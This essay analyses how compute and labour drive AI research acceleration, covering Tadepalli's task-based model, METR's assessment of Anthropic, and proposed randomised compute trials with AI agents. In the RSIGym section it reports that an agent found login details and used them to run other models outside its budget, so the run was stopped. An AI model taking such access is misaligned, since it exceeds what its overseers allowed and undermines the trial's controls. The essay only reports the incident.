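AI systems can't yet do every research task, and this limits what a company gains by running more of them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli separates two ways AI systems improve as researchers. *Capability* is the share of research tasks they can do, and *efficiency* is how much work they do on those tasks per unit of compute. Running more copies of a less capable system doesn't make up for the tasks it can't do. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the standard models of research, a large enough group of first-year computer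 science students would do better research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

His formula for research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here α is the share of tasks that AI systems can do, X is the labour they supply, L is the human staff's labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he sets to 0.61. Once AI systems can do nearly all the tasks, people and AI systems can share the work freely, so research effort is L + X.

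The table applies the formula to a company whose AI systems supply ten times as much labour as its staff, and which then gets ten times the compute to run them.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Research effort with ten times the AI labour | Ceiling with unlimited AI labour, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.05 times | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 5.9 times |
| 80% | 3.3 times | 62 times |
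| 90% | 6.2 times | about 370 times |
| 100% | 9.2 times | none |

When AI systems can do only a quarter of the tasks, running ten times as many of them achieves almost nothing, because people still have to do the rest. The same chips would help more if they ran experiments. The gain from extra AI labour therefore rises steeply as automation nears completion, so estimates of the compute exponent based on today's companies may be much too low for a company that has automated 90 per cent of its research.

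In a similar model, Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples, where AI systems can reach only up to a certain height. Adding more systems clears the lower branches faster, but someone else has to pick the higher apples.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute and the choice of how to split chips between experiments and researchers. This affects his main result, on whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or staff. He calculates two rates of return. The efficiency return is how many times the supply of AI labour doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the same measure for the ceiling that people impose. If both are above 1, each round of progress adds more than enough research capacity to produce the next.

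He estimates the capability return at 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency return at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of his simulations. But if experiments have half the weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula and keep needing as much compute, doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by only 1.4, and the efficiency return falls to about 0.54. Tom Davidson would object that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, in which case the return stays near 1. So whether automated research can speed up without more chips also depends partly on the disputed question of how large a useful experiment must be.

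*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, also examines this loop and, according to METR's *Notes*, whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Like Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish capability from efficiency, but they express their results as elasticities, such as the effect of better models on research output, without deriving them from individual tasks. Tadepalli says his approach needs more assumptions but can make better use of past data. Both approaches need an estimate of how much experiments matter to predict what ten times the compute would do for automated research.

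### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures group, have proposed a thought experiment for judging how much automated researchers could achieve with the same compute. They imagine a company that has fewer and less able researchers than an ordinary AI company and only a week to do research instead of a year, but has enough chips to use a full year's compute in that week. If this slow corporation would make far less progress than the ordinary company, labour and time must matter a great deal. A company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, and so do 50 years of work in a year, should then make far more progress. Someone who thinks the slow corporation would do nearly as well as the ordinary one should expect little from automation.

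Most people will probably think that the slow corporation would do badly, but this doesn't settle how much the fast one would gain, because the loss and the gain can differ in size. Suppose the slow corporation has a fiftieth of the ordinary one's labour, the fast one has 50 times as much, and nothing else differs. With equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas formula, the slow corporation makes a seventh of the ordinary one's progress and the fast one makes seven times as much. With a ρ of −0.4, the slow corporation makes a fourteenth of the progress, but the fast one makes only 3.5 times as much. A sceptic can therefore accept that the slow corporation would fail and still expect only a modest speedup from the fast one.

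The slow corporation also has only a week to run all its experiments, while the fast one has a year, though its researchers spend what feels like decades waiting for results. Neither case shows what researchers would do with much more help and the ordinary amount of time.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Evidence on that case comes from Anthropic, whose staff now use AI systems for much of their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an investigation inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on unreleased models, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment for the investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic gave it free use of its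 models.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also judges overall that progress has roughly doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

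Part of METR's result comes from unreleased models. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-fold acceleration Anthropic had earlier reported in the technical documentation of its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is because METR included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three of these, whose training ended between July and October.

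METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to the use of AI in research, though it is very uncertain about this share and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI systems mainly assist people and rarely contribute entirely on their own.

The result surprised METR's team. They had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to increase enormously to compensate. According to the newsletter thezvi, Greenblatt had also expected less, forecasting a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

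METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also doesn't show that Anthropic already has all the compute its research can use, because the company keeps adding chips and its progress could continue even if research depended heavily on them.

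### What the public can't check

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that revealing what drives the speedup would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis "in the coming weeks". METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration",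 according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The index may exaggerate the acceleration, because it covers well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check. AI systems may be improving more slowly at vaguer work, such as deciding which research is worth doing. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR notes that some growth rates have risen again recently and that the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

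### Working back to an exponent

METR's assessment examines a sharp increase in labour instead of compute. The increase came from AI systems' help, while training compute kept growing at its usual pace. The size of the speedup is therefore evidence about the exponent on labour and, indirectly, the exponent on compute.

First one has to separate software progress from the effect of larger training runs. Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing training compute and half from better software, and call the earlier pace 1. Training compute still contributes 0.5. If software now improves m times as fast as before,

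1.9 = 0.5 + 0.5 × m,

so m is 2.8. Software progress has sped up by more than total progress, because the contribution from compute did not speed up at all. METR's confidence interval gives values of m from 2 to 4.6.

The labour exponent then depends on how much more productive the staff have become. In informal polls on Slack, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If research labour really rose 12-fold and nothing else changed, the exponent is log(2.8)/log(12), or 0.41. The next table varies both assumptions.

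| Productivity gain of the staff | Labour exponent if compute gave 25% of earlier progress | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 6 times | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 4 times | 0.57 | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| 2 times | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Compute could well account for more than half of recent progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that fivefold yearly growth in training compute adds about 10.5 points a year to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is three quarters of the recent yearly rise in the best public score.

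If the labour exponent is 0.41 and the labour and compute exponents add up to 1, the compute exponent is 0.59. Ten times the compute would then make research 3.9 times as fast with the same labour. The calculation from OpenAI's 2024 budget gave the same figure, but both calculations rest on weak numbers, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the result. If the exponents add up to only 0.78, the compute exponent is 0.37 and research would be 2.3 times as fast.

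The calculation also assumes that AI use explains the whole acceleration and that experiment compute kept to its earlier trend. METR guesses that AI use explains 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean AI made software progress only 2.4 times as fast and would lower the labour exponent from 0.41 to 0.36. The assumption about experiment compute is the larger problem, because METR rules out faster growth only for training compute, and Anthropic's combined spending on training, research and internal use grew fivefold in a year. If Anthropic's experiment compute reached twice the level of its earlier trend, and has an exponent of 0.5, it alone made research 1.4 times as fast. A 12-fold gain in labour would then explain the rest with an exponent of only 0.27.

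One speedup also cannot identify the shape of the production function. The CES formula with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4 predicts that 12 times the labour makes research 2.6 times as fast, close to the 2.8 that the Cobb-Douglas calculation uses. The two formulas also roughly agree on the effect of ten times the compute today, which the CES formula puts at 4.2 times the speed. Before AI systems added to labour, the same formula put it at only 2.4 times. If compute and labour are complements, AI assistance has therefore made chips much more valuable for experiments, even without counting the chips that run the assistants.

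Under the CES formula, unlimited further labour could make research only about 2.2 times as fast as it is now, while the Cobb-Douglas formula sets no limit. METR expected no significant bottleneck over the coming year. That is slight evidence against a low limit, but a company with growing compute might not reach such a limit within a year anyway.

### Are the researchers twelve times as productive?

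Infobae reports that METR regards the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait for an experiment, a decision or a colleague. The employees' average estimate had also doubled in a few months, from about six times with the earlier model Mythos 5. The index measures progress over a whole year, so the average help during that year is more relevant than the help in October. A sixfold average raises the labour exponent to 0.57.

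Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a clearer definition. It uses the term *serial labour acceleration* for a gain as useful as having every employee work several hours in each hour, without AI help. By this definition, a fourfold gain would have to apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. According to the essay, Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have provided this much, although employees had reported a fourfold gain.

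Records of finished work suggest a lower bound on the gain in researchers' output, but only under strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argues that this implies each researcher's total output more than doubled. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in a Cobb-Douglas formula for research work, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which may not be true of AI-written code. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

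People outside Anthropic report smaller gains. METR (2026) surveyed people on how much AI raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate such gains. The survey's respondents did not have Anthropic's unreleased models, so the gap between their estimates and Anthropic's may be partly real.

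A twofold gain from AI assistance can't easily explain what METR measured at Anthropic. Even if only a quarter of earlier progress came from compute, the labour exponent would have to be 1.1, meaning that progress would rise more than proportionally with labour alone. Either Anthropic's researchers gained considerably more than twofold, or something besides AI assistance contributed more than METR thinks, such as experiment compute, new staff or a good run of discoveries.

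### How firm is the acceleration?

Public results alone leave room for doubt about whether progress has sped up. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024, with no doubling in the past year. Thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but argues that this reading no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

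METR's estimate also depends on how one analyses the scores. According to Bot Mutiny, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across alternative methods, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, making its later growth look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

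If the estimate of a 1.4-fold overall speedup is right and half of earlier progress came from compute, software progress sped up 1.8 times instead of 2.8. The exponent on labour would then be 0.24 if labour increased 12-fold, or 0.42 if it increased fourfold.

The faster pace may also fade if AI systems stop getting better at helping researchers, as it does after any one-time increase in inputs. Anthropic's staff got better AI assistants several times during the year METR studied, so the measured pace includes new gains from each upgrade.

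## Which experiments would give an answer?

The most direct way to measure the compute exponent is to keep a research team and its questions the same, give the team ten times the compute, and see how much faster it makes progress. Past data can't show this because staff, compute and AI assistance usually grew together, as they did at the company METR investigated.

The trial also has to keep the deadline the same and add compute by adding chips. If a team instead used its old chips for ten times as long, it would also have ten times as long to think. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well people and AI systems design experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round.

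Every team's methods should then go through the same final training run. Otherwise a team with ten times the compute could get better test scores just by training a larger model.

Extra compute should be assigned to teams at random, because managers may favour teams that are already doing well. Tests of AI agents have a similar problem. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that runs of the same agent and model scored higher when they used more of their compute, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. But an agent whose search is going well may keep running, so using more compute could be a result of success.

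### What Ho and Whitfill proposed

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have proposed randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each researcher improves AI software. They think theory and statistics have already revealed most of what they can with the existing data, and that experiments are now a better use of effort.

They also want scaling studies, which test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. These would help settle how large a useful experiment has to be, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree. Another proposal is to measure how much of software progress comes from better data, by controlling which data and algorithms each model uses.

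Researchers have run some of these experiments at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs at several sizes, and the experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website paired seven years of methods with seven years of data. But no AI company appears to have published a trial that gave comparable human teams different compute budgets.

Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything. Testing a method at full size takes as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. Turning a trial's results into a forecast also requires a formula, which may be wrong.

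### A trial with four arms

Suppose a company has many similar teams and randomly assigns each to one of four arms for six months. It then measures how much each team's methods improve software efficiency. The results in this table are invented.

| Arm | People | Compute | Gain in software efficiency | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1.50 times | 1 |
| More compute | 1 | 10 | 1.66 times | 1.25 |
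| Less compute | 1 | 0.1 | 1.18 times | 0.4 |
| Both doubled | 2 | 2 | 1.91 times | 1.6 |

Because gains in efficiency compound, the last column compares their logarithms. With more compute, for example, the speed is log(1.66) / log(1.50), or 1.25. The exponents follow from the speeds:

- compute exponent when adding compute: log(1.25) / log(10) = 0.10
- compute exponent when cutting compute: log(0.4) / log(0.1) = 0.40
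- λ, from doubling both: log(1.6) / log(2) = 0.68

Because of the parallelisation penalty, doubling both inputs adds only 60 per cent to the speed.

These teams are close to compute saturation. They need much of their compute, since losing nine tenths of it makes them 60 per cent slower, but having ten times more makes them only 25 per cent faster. If the cut had made almost no difference, the teams would have had far more compute than they could use. If the extra compute had made them four times as fast, it would have shown that compute was scarce.

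To measure the elasticity of substitution, the company needs another arm with more people and the same compute. It can calculate a value from the four arms alone only by assuming that the CES formula is right. With the penalty included, these results fit a weight on compute of about 0.31 and a ρ of about −1, which makes the elasticity 0.5. Unlimited compute would then make research only 1.29 times as fast. But six months might have been too short for the teams to learn how to use the extra chips, in which case the calculated elasticity would be too low.

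Adding people is a separate way to test which formula is right, though doubling the number may not be enough. With the fitted values, the CES formula predicts that twice as many people would make research 1.33 times as fast. A Cobb-Douglas formula with the same weight and penalty predicts 1.38 times, and no realistic trial could detect the difference. With ten times as many people, the predictions are 1.9 and 2.9 times.

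The number of teams also matters. Suppose the speeds of similar teams typically vary by a factor of 1.5 (a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms). The company would then need about 26 teams in each arm for the 25 per cent gain to be twice its standard error, but only two in each for the 60 per cent loss. Finding out whether a large cut hurts therefore takes far fewer teams than finding out whether a large increase helps.

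### What could go wrong

A short trial could understate the value of compute, because a team that gets ten times the chips has to write new tools and learn to plan more experiments at once. It could also overstate it if a backlog of ideas causes an early burst of findings. Measuring progress every month for a year or two would help separate these temporary effects from the lasting one.

Teams may also change what they study depending on how much compute they have. Those with more might turn to methods that work only in large models, while those with less might switch to writing better prompts. Assigning every team the same questions makes the arms comparable, but it leaves out part of the benefit of more compute, which is being able to study different questions. The company could run the trial once with assigned questions and once with only a common goal, such as producing the best model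 for a given amount of training compute.

If a team given ten times the compute finds a better training method and the other teams adopt it, they speed up too, and the measured benefit of the extra compute shrinks. Keeping the method secret would prevent this but slow the company down, which is a reason for companies not to run such an experiment.

A small team may be a poor model of a whole company or field. It can borrow ideas from outside, so a cut to its compute alone slows it less than the same cut to everyone's compute would. Doubling a team of four also causes different coordination problems from doubling a company of 5,000.

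How progress is scored can change the conclusion. In TasteVal, the best AI models' efficiency in using compute, compared with human experts, has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. In the same runs, their final results have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. If organisers chose the score after seeing the results, they could pick the one that supported the conclusion they preferred. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends that researchers choose the budgets in advance, use the same tasks at every budget, and where possible keep graders from knowing which budget a result came from.

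A company could avoid some of these problems with a smaller trial. Teams already request more compute than they get, so it could hold a lottery among the requests it finds hardest to decide on and compare what the winners and losers achieve. This would measure the value of slightly more compute with little disruption, but would provide little evidence about the effect of ten times more.

### AI agents as test subjects

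AI agents make better test subjects than people in several ways. A researcher can start identical copies from the same point, give them different budgets and repeat the trial without the copies remembering the last one. The copies can't pass results to one another unless the researcher lets them. It is even practical to give one group ten times as much labour as another.

AI agents are also much cheaper than people. In TasteVal, people and AI systems designed experiments for eight AI research problems, each with up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, while another AI agent wrote the code. A run cost $9,123 on average with a human expert, mostly because of pay, and $282 with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models. At these prices, running each of the four arms 48 times would cost about $2.2 million with people and $107,000 with agents, if the cost of pay and AI use depends only on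 the amount of labour.

The result might not apply to a leading AI company, though, because the compute exponent can depend on the mix of compute and labour. At $2.50 an hour, the chip accounts for about 1 per cent of the cost of a human run and 35 per cent of the cost of an Opus 5.5 run. By Whitfill's figures, compute was around 59 per cent of OpenAI's research budget in 2024. A trial should start from a mix similar to that of the companies it is meant to describe.

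#### Changing one input

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the arm with more compute. It gave AI agents a budget for improving a smaller model. The budget paid for training the model, running it and generating data, and the agents' own thinking was billed separately. The study also ran two agents, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on two of the tasks with $1,000 instead of $500.

Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than 3 percentage points. In the fourth, Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored 6 points lower. With a single run for each agent, task and budget, these differences could easily be due to chance. No run used its whole budget, so doubling the budget didn't necessarily double the compute used. In the main runs with $500, one agent spent only 6.5 per cent of its total budget. A proper trial should record both the compute available to the agents and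 the compute they use.

Agents may also break the rules of such a trial. In another run, Opus 5 found login details that let it run other AI models without using up its budget. Meng and colleagues stopped that run and left it out of their results.

Jaffe and Sherburn came close to testing the arm with more labour when they made Opus 5 think more but kept the same limit on experiment compute. In their most demanding setting, the agent could not sit idle during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. It made more predictions, read more of the literature and decided in advance when to abandon an experiment. It also used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as in the highest ordinary setting, so it could reach the same result with 28 per cent less compute.

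If that gain is real, thinking can replace some experiment compute, which counts against an elasticity near zero. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect. Estimating the elasticity would also require runs in which the same agents had more compute.

#### Changing both inputs

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which each AI worker has its own chip, so adding workers increases labour and compute together. The workers competed in 30 machine learning contests that people had already entered. The table gives their average percentile among the human entrants, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points.

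| Workers and chips | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Four workers achieved in 3 hours what one worker achieved in 24, so four times the inputs gave about eight times the speed. With a parallelisation penalty, the speedup would have been less than four times. But doubling the inputs from four workers to eight made almost no difference after a day. No single value of λ fits both results, so a trial that only doubled people and compute could be a poor guide to the effect of a larger increase.

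Hambardzumyan and colleagues think a single worker gets stuck improving one kind of solution, while several workers explore more widely and build on one another's best attempts. Eight workers that shared nothing soon levelled off at about the score one worker eventually reached. This fits the argument that a second laboratory adds little if it keeps its discoveries to itself. The difference between four and eight workers could be small partly because of the scoring, since each further rise in percentile means beating stronger competitors.

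#### Wasted compute

More chips also help less if agents use them badly. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026), in *ComputeWise*, found that agents without special help spent only 52 per cent of their chip time on work that the answer needed. Another 22 per cent went on unnecessary work, and the chips were idle for the remaining 26 per cent. Neither telling the agents to keep every chip busy nor giving them job-scheduling software solved the problem.

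Combining instructions with ordinary code removed more than 80 per cent of the extra time across five models. A trial of the same model could therefore find different compute exponents before and after such an improvement. Pakhomov and colleagues ran hundreds of tests cheaply by replaying recorded experiments on a simulated chip. This is a good way to study waste, but a recording can't show what a new experiment would have discovered.

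### Agents that left their budget unspent

Most of these tests have a clear score that an agent can try to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied less well-defined work. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and the other on detecting changes in tables of data. The model had six days to answer each question and write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. It had $3,000 to spend on running the model and a separate allowance of chips for experiments.

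The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original papers' authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, then dropped them after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five.

Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They also had computing resources left. The reviewers mainly objected to the choice of experiments and data, not to the number of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues therefore doubt that more time or resources would have changed the outcome much.

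The $3,000 paid for the agents' thinking, so the unspent money is mainly a sign that the agents did not make good use of more labour. The leftover chips are more relevant to the value of compute. But Kirgis and colleagues did not vary either budget, and an agent that stopped early might have done better if made to continue. In their pilot runs, the same model did worse when it wasn't allowed to reason at length, so more thinking of the right kind did help.

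A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the second question instead spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining, and had little money left to test its best idea properly. Its paper had many of the same faults. Poor judgement can therefore leave a budget unspent or use it up too soon.

In a four-arm trial, agents like the two that stopped early would probably gain nothing from ten times the compute. They would look as if they already had enough, but a better researcher might use the extra compute well. The answer may also change as models improve. In TasteVal, 21 per cent of runs with GPT-5 improved their result after the first 30 of their 40 chip hours, compared with 43 per cent of runs with Fable 5.1, a newer model.

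AI agents' poor judgement on open-ended questions may matter less for software efficiency, which is easier to measure than the quality of a research paper. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the same study, notes that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems more efficient. A trial on such tasks could measure how much compute helps with this work, but it would leave out the choice of which problems to work on.
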